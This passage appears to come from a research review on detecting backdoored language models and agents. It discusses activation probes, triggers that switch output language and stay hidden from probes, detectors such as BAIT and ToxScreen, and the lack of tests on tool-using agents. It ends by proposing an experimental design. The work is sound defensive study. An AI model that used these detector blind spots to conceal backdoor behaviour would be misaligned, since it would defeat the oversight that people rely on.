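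The AUC here measures how well a probe separates moments when a model is about to misbehave from moments when it isn't. A user who checks the model before using it doesn't know the trigger, so they may never produce a moment of the first kind. This objection, which Bullwinkel and colleagues raise, limits probes to monitoring an agent that is already at work. Such monitoring could still stop a harmful action before the agent carries it out.

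*Lazare, veni foras* (2026), a paper about an attack on AI agents, reports one of the few tests of probes on agents. For three models, its probes distinguished contexts (everything the model had read so far) with a trigger from contexts without one in more than 96% of cases. In some of these contexts, the trigger was in what the agent observed. But the probes were trained on labelled examples containing the trigger. A classifier could also partly distinguish runs with the trigger from runs without it before the trigger appeared, so other differences between the runs may account for some of the probes' accuracy.

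Probes can also miss a backdoor if they are trained to detect the wrong thing. In Gaperon, a family of models with harmless backdoors, certain trigger words switch the output from English to another language. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) found that language probes still classified the text as English through the middle and later layers of one of these models, even though the model had already read the trigger and went on to switch to French. *LLM Forensics* (2026), using triggers known in advance, did find internal features connected with the switch, and turning some of them off suppressed it. A probe trained to recognise harmful plans could similarly miss a backdoor whose signal doesn't resemble a harmful plan until the last moment.

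### Few tests with tools

Detectors have been tested on whether they can tell trojaned language models from clean ones, but the models in those tests wrote replies, code or summaries. The ToxScreen models only answered or classified prompts. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* used agents with tools, but it studied backdoor removal. *Lazare, veni foras* measured how well probes classify contexts. None of these studies reports a false positive rate and a miss rate for a set of clean and trojaned agents that use tools.

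The results for text may not carry over to agents. Tool calls have a strict format, so even a clean agent repeats many of the same sequences. A detector that looks for unusually predictable output, as BAIT does, might flag these as an attacker's text. A harmful action can also differ from task to task, which would make it harder for such a detector to find.

A direct test would follow the design of ToxScreen. An experimenter would train agents on the same records of tool use, with and without poisoned examples, check that the backdoors work, and run each detector on every agent. The trojaned agents in the decontamination study show that the first step is feasible. The clean agents would show whether a detector responds to the backdoor or just to ordinary tool use.
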